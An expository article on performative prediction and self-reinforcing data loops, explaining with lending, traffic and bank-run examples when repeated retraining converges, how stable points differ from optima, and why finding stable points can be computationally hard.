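# Performative Prediction and Self-Reinforcing Data Loops in Learning Systems

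## How a model's outputs become its training data

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), traces the adjective to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an act, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. In machine learning, the effect is usually a loop. An organisation acts on a model's predictions, people respond, and their behaviour becomes training data for the next version of the model. Some loops settle down after a few rounds, while others turn a small early error into a large one.

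*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, in which a bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and charges a high interest rate to cover it. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk of default. If the bank later retrains its model on repayment records, the extra defaults enter the data as evidence that applicants of this kind are risky.

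The loop has five parts. The model turns facts about an applicant into a risk score, and the decision turns the score into an interest rate or a refusal. The response is what the borrower then does, which depends partly on the decision. Recording puts some or all of the outcomes into a dataset. The update fits a new model to that dataset, and the bank uses the new model for its next scores. There is no loop if the bank never reuses its outcomes, though its scores may still do harm.

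Higher interest rates make borrowers more likely to default, but the effect was small in a trial described in *The Difficulties of Financial Inclusion via Large Banks* (Castellanos et al., 2019). A Mexican bank randomly assigned 162,000 existing cardholders to annual rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45 per cent, combined with different minimum payments, for 26 months. About 19 per cent of borrowers defaulted in that time. Cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points lowered the default rate by 2.5 points, or roughly a twelfth of a point for each point of interest, but did not lower it among the newest borrowers.

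### Changes in the world and changes in the record

When a borrower defaults at 45 per cent interest but would have repaid at 15, the higher rate has changed the outcome. Refusing a loan may leave the applicant just as reliable as before, but it changes what the bank records. The bank never learns whether that person would have repaid, so its new data contain nobody whom the old model scored as too risky. This selective recording also occurs when police record crime mainly in the areas they patrol because of a model's predictions.

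*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and divides feedback loops more finely, into five kinds. A decision can change the person, as when news recommendations shift a reader's opinions, or the outcome, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. It can change a measurement, such as a credit score that rises after a loan is repaid. It can determine which outcomes enter the training set. It can also change who uses the system. For example, people with foreign accents who get poor service from a voice assistant may stop using it, leaving the company with even less of their speech to train on. Lending can involve all five kinds at once.

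The remedy depends on which route is at work. If a bank lacks data on the applicants it normally refuses, it can lend to a few of them and record whether they repay. But if the interest rate is part of what determines a borrower's risk, there is no "true" risk apart from the rate to observe, and the bank has to learn how default varies with the rate it charges.

Feedback can also reduce errors. In a recommender simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest in an item. The underestimate shrank to about zero as new clicks updated each user's history.

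### Stable points and optima

Let θ be the model's parameters, and let z = (x, y) be a case with features x and outcome y. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on that case. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, regardless of the model. Perdomo and colleagues replace that fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ. The map's sensitivity, ε, is an upper bound on how far the distribution moves per unit change in θ.

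Repeated retraining means fitting each new model to the data that the last one produced:

θ(next) = the θ′ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ′), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable point is a θ that this step leaves unchanged. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

The performative optimum is the θ with the lowest performative risk. The formula for performative risk differs from the formula for retraining only in that the data change with θ, rather than staying fixed while the candidate θ′ varies.

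Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this feedback with a biased coin, but the same example works with borrowers. Suppose half the borrowers are risky (X = 1) and half are safe (X = −1). The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θX. The actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ sets the difference between the groups that would exist without feedback and ε is the strength of the feedback. Under squared loss, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

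With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable point is θ = 0.25, where the model predicts that 75 per cent of the risky group will default, and 75 per cent do. At the optimum, θ is about 0.33. The model now predicts 83 per cent and only 77 per cent default, yet its expected loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188). Expected squared loss has two components, the squared gap between the predicted and actual rates and the variance of individual outcomes, which is highest when the odds are even. The more extreme predictions at the optimum push both groups further from even odds, and this reduces the variance by more than the miscalibration adds to the loss.

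Retraining moves the model away from the optimum. A bank that deployed the optimal model would see fewer defaults in the risky group than the model predicted, refit to θ ≈ 0.27, and then drift back to 0.25.

In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which fits the predictions to the world, from steering, which lowers the loss by changing the world to fit the predictions. The optimum in the example uses both. Compared with the stable point, it leaves the risky group with more defaults and the safe group with fewer. The definition of performative risk does not ensure that a low value is good for the people involved.

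Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the stable point to an echo chamber, since the data collected there give no reason to change the model, even if a quite different model would do better. One can at least check stability easily, by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the model changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to certify an optimum, one would have to know how every other model performs on the data that model would produce.

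Selective recording fits this framework if D(θ) is the distribution of recorded cases. Performative risk then measures errors only on those cases, so a bank's model can have low performative risk even if it is wrong about everyone the bank refused.

### Loop gain

Much of the behaviour of these loops already appears in a one-line rule:

x(next) = a + b·x

Here x might be a group's predicted default rate, in per cent. The term a is everything that does not depend on the last prediction, and b is the loop gain, the factor by which one round of response and retraining multiplies a small change in the model. In the borrower example, retraining gives exactly this rule for θ, with a = μ and b = ε.

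If b is not 1, the rule has one resting point, a/(1 − b). Each round multiplies the distance from that point by b. In the table, a varies so that the resting point is always 20, and x always starts at 24.

| b | a | Successive values of x | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 24, 22, 21, 20.5, 20.25 | settles smoothly |
| −0.5 | 30 | 24, 18, 21, 19.5, 20.25 | settles while swinging from side to side |
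| 1.5 | −10 | 24, 26, 29, 33.5, 40.25 | runs away in one direction |
| −1.5 | 50 | 24, 14, 29, 6.5, 40.25 | runs away in growing swings |

At exactly 1 the value of x moves by a every round, and at exactly −1 it alternates for ever between two values.

A loop that settles can still magnify errors. A mistake in the starting value fades because b shrinks it every round, but a mistake in a recurs every round. Suppose the bank's records overstate default by one point in each round. The resting point then shifts by two points if b = 0.5, by ten if b = 0.9, and by only two thirds of a point if b = −0.5.

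The Mexican trial, in which each point of interest raised default by a twelfth of a point, allows a rough estimate for lending. If a lender adds two points of interest for each point of predicted default, the loop gain is about 0.17, which would inflate a standing error by a fifth. The lender would have to add twelve points of interest for each point of predicted default to reach a gain of 1. The trial's figure is an average for existing customers of one bank, and the estimate leaves out refusals, but it suggests that the interest-rate side of this textbook self-fulfilling loop is fairly weak.

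Some loops have negative gain by design. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) discusses job centres that predict who is likely to stay unemployed and offer those people training. If the training works, a high predicted risk lowers the actual risk. The paper also warns that a pilot can make a model look better than it is. An agency might test its model in Bavaria and then use it across Germany, and in the worst case the people in the sample would behave as the model predicts while the wider population did the opposite.

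The linear rule applies only locally. A default rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a runaway loop eventually reaches a limit and may settle there. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a loop converges, and to what, rather than whether its feedback is positive or negative. They also say that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, but this is too strong for the rule above, under which a loop with a gain of 0.5 has positive feedback and still settles.

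### From prophecy to retraining

The idea is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described, and so invalidate itself. The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that becomes insolvent because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Whoever spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof, a situation Merton called a "reign of error".

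Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, and this exclusion left many of those workers with little choice but to take strikebreaking jobs. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking rather than the reverse, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun to admit Black workers. He discussed self-defeating prophecies, which he called "suicidal", only in a footnote.

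In 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Let ŷ be the forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ, which is the diagonal of a square with ŷ on one axis and R(ŷ) on the other. The curve of R starts on the left edge of the square, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point is correct.

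This argument establishes only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find it, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Even when a correct forecast exists, trial and error may not reach it. In the last two rows of the table, the correct value is 20, and every round of retraining moves further away from it. There may also be several correct forecasts. For Merton's bank, "it will survive" and "it will fail" each come true if everyone believes it.

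Sociologists later studied how theories shape markets. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts Donald MacKenzie's distinction between a model that people merely use, one that changes their behaviour, and one that makes the world resemble the model. Researchers in statistics and machine learning continued to assume a fixed data source until 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues proposed the performative prediction framework.

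Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe several differences between performative prediction and the economists' work of the 1950s. The economists considered the effects of a single public forecast, whereas performative prediction considers the effects of many individual predictions. People may change their features as well as their outcomes. The framework also does not assume that perfect prediction is possible, which is why stable and optimal models can differ. If a forecast were always exactly right, it would have zero loss, and no other model could beat it.

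### Drift and reinforcement learning

Practitioners often encounter performative effects as drift, a change over time in the data a model receives. Ordinary drift can have any cause, such as a recession or a new competitor, and freezing the model does not stop it. In the basic performative setting, the deployed model is the only cause and the map D(·) never changes, so the data distribution stays fixed once the model is no longer updated. A real lender will usually face both kinds of drift, so a shift in its data after a new deployment does not by itself show that the model caused it.

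Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, also deals with actions that change later data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a special case in which the action is the choice of θ and the reward depends on the performative risk. The environment's response depends only on the current model, so there is no sequence of states to plan through. Performative prediction is therefore closer to a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward from each choice, except that here the learner also sees the whole distribution D(θ). Repeated retraining is even more short-sighted, because it treats the latest data as fixed and ignores how the next model will change them.

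The absence of memory is a strong assumption, because a borrower who defaulted under last year's model still has a damaged credit record in this year's data. Rodemann and colleagues therefore use a stateful version, in which the next distribution depends on both the previous distribution and the model.

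## When repeated retraining settles down

Under the linear rule, retraining settles whenever the loop gain is between −1 and 1. A real model has many parameters, and people may not respond to them linearly, but Perdomo and colleagues proved that much the same condition works in general. Their theorem bounds the size of the loop gain by εβ/γ. If this bound is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

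### What the theorem assumes

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes, so it needs a distance between distributions. Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, W₁. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the smallest average distance that the earth must travel to turn one heap into the other. The assumption is

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′

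where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between two sets of parameters. Similar models must produce similar data.

Many organisations act on a cutoff. A school, for example, may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level. A student's prospects jump at the cutoff, but if few students have any one score, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across it, and the data for the whole school change only slightly. The assumption of a finite ε fails when many students share a score, as they may if the model uses only a few coarse features. Farina and Perdomo (2026) therefore overgeneralise in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* when they write that such cutoffs make the distribution map discontinuous, so that no finite ε exists.

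The constant β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change. The gradient lists how fast the loss on a case changes as each parameter changes. If a loss is β-jointly smooth, its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in either the case or the parameters. A small change to one borrower's record then has only a small effect on how that record shifts the model's parameters during training.

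The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. A γ-strongly convex loss satisfies

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

Without its last term, this condition is ordinary convexity, which means the loss never falls below its tangent. The last term makes the loss rise above the tangent at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ. The loss then has no flat bottom, so any dataset has exactly one best model. Logistic regression meets this condition if training penalizes large parameters.

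Let G(θ) be the model that results from retraining on the data D(θ), with unlimited data and an exact fit. The theorem states that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, θ_PS, and after t rounds

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

With a factor of 0.5, the initial error shrinks a thousandfold in ten rounds. The same reduction takes 66 rounds with a factor of 0.9 and 688 with 0.99. A lender that needs a year to see how borrowers respond would wait 66 years at a factor of 0.9, so theoretical convergence may be of little practical use.

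### Why retraining brings models together

Two hypothetical banks operate in identical towns. The first deploys model θ, the second deploys model θ′, and each retrains on its own data. The second bank's new model, G(θ′), is the best fit to that bank's data, so the gradient of the loss, averaged over those data, is zero at G(θ′).

We now evaluate the same model on the first bank's data. The two datasets are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart, and the average gradient changes by at most β per unit of that distance. The first bank's average gradient at G(θ′) therefore has length at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

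Strong convexity converts this slope into a distance. In a bowl with curvature of at least γ, the slope at distance r from the bottom is at least γr, and the bottom of the first bank's bowl is G(θ). Hence

γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖

and dividing by γ gives the theorem's first inequality. The difference between the datasets pushes the two new models apart, while the curvature of the loss holds them together. (If the best fit lies on the edge of the permitted range, the gradient there need not be zero, but a slightly longer argument gives the same inequality.)

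By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most a fixed factor below 1. Each step is then at most that factor times the length of the previous one, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the sequence converges. There cannot be two stable points, because retraining would leave both unchanged, and the distance between them would not shrink.

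*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rate εβ/γ cannot be improved without further assumptions, because there is a problem on which retraining converges no faster than εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues also give examples in which retraining fails when any one of their assumptions is dropped.

### The borrowers again, round by round

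In the borrower example, squared loss has β = γ = 2, so the theorem's factor is the loop gain, ε. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, each round of retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0, the next four models are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and the distance to the stable point at 0.25 shrinks by four fifths each time.

The performative risk comes from averaging the squared loss over both groups:

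PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

Its two components are the variance, 1/4 − (μ + εθ)², and the squared gap between predicted and actual default rates, (θ − μ − εθ)². The table shows both components for three models, along with the risky group's default rates.

| Model | Predicted default | Actual default | Variance | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retrained model, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
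| Stable point, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimum, θ = 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

Unless ε is zero, moving θ slightly away from the stable point in the right direction always brings some gain by lowering the variance. The gap is zero at the stable point, so a tiny change in θ barely affects the squared gap, but the variance changes in proportion to that change.

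### How far the stable point can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between any stable point and any performative optimum:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change as the data change, and d is the distance between the stable model and the optimum. On the stable model's data, strong convexity makes the optimum's loss at least γd²/2 higher than the stable model's. The optimum's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Switching between the two datasets changes the optimum's loss by at most Lεd, so γd²/2 is at most Lεd, which gives the bound. The argument does not require retraining to converge.

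In the borrower example, predictions are valid probabilities only if θ is at most ½, which makes L equal to 1. The bound is then 0.2, while the true distance is 0.083. A companion bound on the difference in performative risk is 0.44, which is too weak to exclude any model, because every model with θ between 0 and ½ has a performative risk between 0.183 and 0.25.

The distance bound can also be useless when the response is strong, even though retraining converges. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.7, retraining has a gain of 0.7 and settles at θ = 0.333, where the performative risk is 0.139. The optimum is θ = ½, where the model predicts that everyone in the risky group will default and 95 per cent do. The performative risk there is 0.05, about a third as much. The bound on the distance is 0.7, which is more than the full range of θ from 0 to ½. The bound is similarly weak if the loss changes steeply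 with the data or has little curvature.

The performative risk in the last example is also concave, meaning that its graph curves downwards like a hill. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the risk can be concave even when retraining is sure to converge. If negative values of θ are allowed, a downhill search that starts below −0.25 ends at θ = −½, where the risk is 0.25. The optimum can therefore be hard to find even when the stable point is easy to find.

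A penalty on large parameters raises γ, which makes retraining settle faster and tightens the distance bound for the penalised loss. In the original borrower example, adding θ² to the loss halves the loop gain to 0.1 but also moves the stable point from 0.25 to 0.11. The bank then predicts that 61 per cent of the risky group will default when 72 per cent do, and further retraining does not correct the error.

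### Small steps and limited data

Instead of refitting a model completely, an organisation can adjust it slightly after each round. Repeated gradient descent takes one step of size η against the average gradient of the latest data:

θ(next) = θ − η × the average of ∇ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

For gradient descent, Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence only under a stricter condition than for full retraining. Even with very small steps, they needed ε < γ/(β + γ), which is half the retraining threshold when β = γ. They left open whether the stricter condition was necessary, and later work by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues and by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao showed that it was not. As Farina and Perdomo restate these results, gradient descent converges whenever εβ/γ < 1, even if it uses just one new case per step. The expected squared distance from the stable point then falls roughly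 in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

Small steps can also settle some loops that full retraining cannot. Suppose each round moves the model only a fraction s of the way to the fully retrained one. Under the linear rule, the gain changes from b to 1 − s(1 − b). With s = 0.2, a gain of −1.5 becomes 0.5, so the growing swings die out. A gain of 1.5 becomes 1.1, so the loop still diverges, but more slowly. Small steps prevent overshooting, but they do not stop a prediction from reinforcing itself. The theorem does not separate these cases because εβ/γ bounds the size of the gain regardless of its sign.

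With finite samples, retraining can only get close to the stable point. The original guarantee requires ε < γ/(2β), and the number of cases needed per round to get within a distance δ grows like 1/(εδ)^m, where m counts the features and the outcome together. With ten features and one outcome, halving δ multiplies the number of cases needed by about 2,000. The proof needs so many cases because the sample must be close to the full distribution in earth mover's distance, which is difficult in many dimensions. The result for gradient descent avoids this requirement.

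### Retraining in simulated credit markets

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. A logistic regression predicted default from ten features, three of which applicants could alter: their use of existing credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Applicants changed these features to lower their predicted risk, subject to a penalty that grew with the square of the change, so each feature shifted by −ε times its coefficient in the model. The changes did not affect whether anyone defaulted.

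Full retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Gradient descent behaved similarly but converged more slowly. Of the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition for full retraining. None met the original condition for gradient descent, so that condition was stricter than necessary.

The simulation is less informative about actual lending, because the researchers chose a response with finite sensitivity. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. The Mexican trial gives a rough estimate of the gain for average default rates, but estimating ε for a whole credit model would require data on how applicants respond to changes in every parameter.

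### Neural networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) solves part of this problem by measuring changes in predictions rather than in parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the network's weights. Measuring predictions is also more realistic, since applicants respond to the scores they receive and rarely know the parameters behind them.

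Their condition for convergence is √(Cε)·M/γ < 1, where γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction and M is the steepest slope of the loss. The sensitivity ε now compares the change in the data with the average squared change in predictions. The constant C is needed because this average depends on the population used to compute it.

In exchange, the response has to meet a stricter condition. Mofakhami and colleagues measure changes in the data by the χ² divergence, which compares how common each kind of case is before and after. The divergence is infinite if the response creates a kind of case that did not exist before, so applicants can become more or less likely to have a given combination of features, but none can have a new one. The researchers show that if changes were measured by the earth mover's distance instead, retraining could alternate between two models forever,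 no matter how small ε was.

They tested a small network on the same credit dataset, but this time rejected applicants replaced the features they could change with those of a randomly chosen person. The probability of rejection was the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and the convergence factor was (1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 if δ exceeds 0.5. For networks of a fixed size, the theorem is weaker: it requires δ above about 0.67 and guarantees only that retraining ends near a stable model, at a distance that depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictor.

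Retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, as the theory predicted. But δ = 0.9 is an easy test for a theory of feedback, because at least 90 per cent of applicants face rejection whatever the network predicts, so the network has little influence on the data.

### Retraining on data from earlier rounds

Khorsandi and colleagues show that reusing old training data, which many organisations keep, can make retraining converge for a wider class of problems. In a framework close to that of Mofakhami and colleagues, ordinary retraining is guaranteed to converge if √ε·M/γ is below 1. Training on an equal mix of data from the last two rounds raises this limit to 2/√3 (about 1.155), provided that the population does not change too much between models (C close to 1). Mixing the data does not change the stable points.

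Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem that satisfies the original theorem's assumptions but in which no weighting of past datasets can reduce the convergence factor below half of εβ/γ.

The linear rule suggests that old data help against overshooting but delay the correction of errors in a loop with positive gain. If each round responds to the average of the last two values, a loop with a gain of −1.5 settles, and its swings shrink by about 13 per cent per round. With a gain of 0.5, however, each round leaves 64 per cent of the error, compared with 50 per cent when only the latest value is used. If each round averages the entire history at that gain, the error falls like one over the square root of the number of rounds, so a thousandfold reduction takes about a million rounds instead of ten.

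Khorsandi and colleagues also ran a credit simulation with the random-replacement response. They measured how much a model's loss changed when applicants responded to it. Training on two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved this change in the early rounds, and longer windows reduced it further by smaller amounts. The researchers take this as evidence of faster convergence. But averaging over rounds also tends to make the model change less from one round to the next, which by itself lowers the measure, so a lower value does not directly show how far the model still is from the stable point.

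Old data still come from earlier versions of the model, but anchor data do not depend on the model's outputs, so they weaken the loop itself. In Lee and Zrnic's *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), a share α of the dataset comes from a source that the model does not affect, which lowers the convergence factor from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If the original factor is 1.5, a share of 40 per cent lowers it to 0.9.

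If the outside source changes over time, the stable point moves with it. If the stable point moves by a distance v in each round and the convergence factor is k, the model eventually trails it by at most v/(1 − k). That is two rounds of movement at k = 0.5 and ten at k = 0.9. Lee and Zrnic show that the total excess loss relative to the moving stable point depends on how far that point travels. Retraining works well if the source changes slowly, but the model may never catch up if the source changes quickly.

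### At the threshold and beyond it

Stable points can exist even when εβ/γ is above 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the set of possible parameters is bounded, and the sensitivity is finite. But retraining may not reach one. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), once εβ/γ can be even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point by any method is in the worst case as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known fast method.

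Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by letting the organisation choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the whole mixture produced. They show that an equal mixture of all the models deployed by any "no-regret" learner becomes stable over time, however people respond. A no-regret learner is one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, such as gradient descent on a convex loss with suitable step sizes.

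Stability of a mixture is much weaker than stability of a single model, because the deployed model may keep changing forever while the mixture settles. A stable mixture can also predict poorly. Suppose everyone defaults if the predicted rate is ½ or less, and nobody defaults if it is higher. Then no single model is stable. An equal mixture of two models, one predicting just below ½ and the other just above, is almost stable, because half of the pooled borrowers default and no fixed prediction does better than ½. The bank's forecasts are then no better than tossing a coin, even though it could predict every default perfectly from which model it had deployed.

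Farina and Perdomo (2026) connect the two kinds of stability in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*. They give an algorithm that finds a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture for any convex loss. If εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in that mixture produces a single stable model. This holds even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining may never settle.

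The algorithm needs roughly d·log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted excess loss. This number does not grow as εβ/γ approaches 1, whereas ordinary retraining becomes steadily slower. For a credit score with a dozen parameters, the algorithm could take hundreds fewer rounds than ordinary retraining. For a neural network with a million parameters, it would take millions of deployments, and Farina and Perdomo note that a large social media platform may manage only a few dozen a year.

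## When the response is too strong or too slow

The convergence theorem assumes a smooth, curved loss and a population that does not respond too strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues show with small examples that retraining may never converge if any one of these assumptions fails.

### How retraining fails

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app whose advice sends so many drivers down a country road that the road jams. This example fits one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples. Let θ be the app's forecast probability of a jam, which every driver sees. If θ is below ½, everyone takes the road and it jams (y = 1). If θ is ½ or more, everyone avoids it and it stays clear (y = 0).

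Under the squared loss (y − θ)², retraining sets the next forecast equal to the last outcome. A forecast of 1 keeps the road clear, so the next forecast is 0. That forecast causes a jam, so the next is 1, and the forecasts keep alternating. No stable point exists, because no forecast equals the outcome it produces. Each of these alternating forecasts has a loss of 1, the worst possible. The performative optimum is θ = ½, with a loss of ¼, but the app would then forecast even odds of a jam every night while the road stayed clear.

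The sensitivity ε is infinite in this example, since a tiny change in the forecast near ½ redirects every driver at once. But retraining can also fail when the response is very weak, if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues take the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the response y = εθ. After deploying θ, the organisation picks the θ′ that minimises

βεθ·θ′

This is a straight line in θ′, so its lowest point is at one end of the range, −1 if θ is positive and 1 if θ is negative. Starting from θ = 0.001, retraining gives −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on. A smaller ε makes the line flatter but leaves its lowest point at the same end, so the jumps occur for every positive ε.

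The stable point in this case is θ = 0. It is also the optimum, because the performative risk is βεθ². Retraining nevertheless jumps between the two worst models, one on either side of it. Adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ′² moves the minimum to −(εβ/γ)θ, so the loop gain is −εβ/γ and retraining settles at 0 whenever γ exceeds εβ. Curvature therefore determines whether the loop settles, whereas in ordinary supervised learning it mainly makes training faster.

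A kink in the loss can also keep retraining from converging. Perdomo and colleagues use the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. If C is large, retraining from θ = 2 alternates forever between 2 and −1/(2ε). The second value is −5 when ε = 0.1 and −50 when ε = 0.01. The swing is wider when the response is weaker because the first term stops falling only when yθ reaches −1, and a smaller y requires a θ that is larger in magnitude.

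The remaining counterexample has a smooth, curved loss but too strong a response. With squared loss and y = 1 + εθ, retraining follows the linear rule with a gain of ε. There is no stable point at ε = 1, and retraining diverges at higher values.

### Self-negating and self-fulfilling predictions

The traffic forecast is self-negating because predicting a higher chance of a jam makes a jam less likely, whereas the bank's credit score is self-fulfilling. Suppose the prediction is a single number θ and the outcome it produces is R(θ), as in the forecasting problem of the 1950s. Under squared loss, θ is a stable point when R(θ) = θ, and the loop gain is the slope of R.

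If the response is self-negating, R falls as θ rises, so it meets the diagonal at most once. That meeting is the only possible stable point, and the danger is that the loop overshoots it. If the response is self-fulfilling, R rises with θ and can meet the diagonal several times, in which case where the loop ends depends on the starting model.

Merton's bank run gives a simple case. Suppose a forecaster publishes the share θ of small banks that will fail this year, and depositors withdraw money accordingly. Let the share that actually fail be

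R(θ) = ½ + 1.2(θ − ½) − 1.6(θ − ½)³

This curve meets the diagonal at about 15, 50 and 85 per cent. The table shows two forecasters, one starting below 50 per cent and the other above, who retrain each year on the latest failures.

| Round | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low first forecast | 45% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| High first forecast | 55% | 62% | 74% | 84% | 85% |

A gap of 10 points in the first forecast grows to 70 points. All three meeting points are performatively stable because retraining would leave each unchanged. But small errors grow at the middle point, where the loop gain is 1.2, and shrink at the outer two, where it is 0.6.

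The forecaster who ends at 85 per cent sees 85 per cent of the banks fail, so nothing in the data suggests that the forecast caused most of the failures. The performative risk is also no lower at the better outcome. Expected squared loss is 0.125 at both outer points, because outcomes are equally predictable whether 15 or 85 per cent of banks fail. To reach the better outcome, the forecaster would have to publish a figure below 50 per cent, against all the recent evidence, and depositors would have to believe it.

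A loop can have several stable points only if the response is strong somewhere. If R(θ) = θ at two points, the average slope of R between them is 1. A loop whose gain is below 1 everywhere therefore has at most one stable point, and its starting model has no long-run effect.

### Why a stable point can be hard to find

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, published in January 2026, shows that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard just past the contraction threshold. A better method might still find a stable point in some cases where retraining fails, but an efficient method that works in all of them is unlikely to exist.

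PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. In a standard example, a network of one-way paths has at most one way in and one way out of each junction. The network is too large to draw, but a short program gives the neighbours of any junction. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of some path. An end must exist, but walking to it may take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class.

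Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, is one of the hardest problems in PPAD. Nobody has found a fast general method for these problems or proved that none exists.

The proof turns a hard problem into a population. Let T be a function for which it is hard to find a point that T leaves unchanged. Suppose that people respond to a model θ with data centred on

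g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ)

where λ is small. Under squared loss, retraining returns g(θ), which is a small step from θ towards T(θ). A stable model is a point where this step has zero length, so finding one solves the original problem. If L limits how fast T can change, the sensitivity of this population is at most 1 + λL, which is barely above 1 when λ is small.

The required tolerance determines how far above 1 εβ/γ must be for the problem to become hard. With parameters between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the problem is already hard for populations with εβ/γ no higher than about 1.07, even if the loss is quadratic and the response is linear. The difficulty comes from the limits on the parameters. Without them, a stable point under quadratic loss and linear response would just be the solution of a set of linear equations. Fast methods exist when εβ/γ is much closer to 1, including some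 for values slightly above 1.

The paper also considers methods that can learn about the population only by trying a model and seeing what retraining returns. A real lender is in a similar position, because it has no formula for how its applicants respond. Just above the threshold, the number of trials these methods need can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD.

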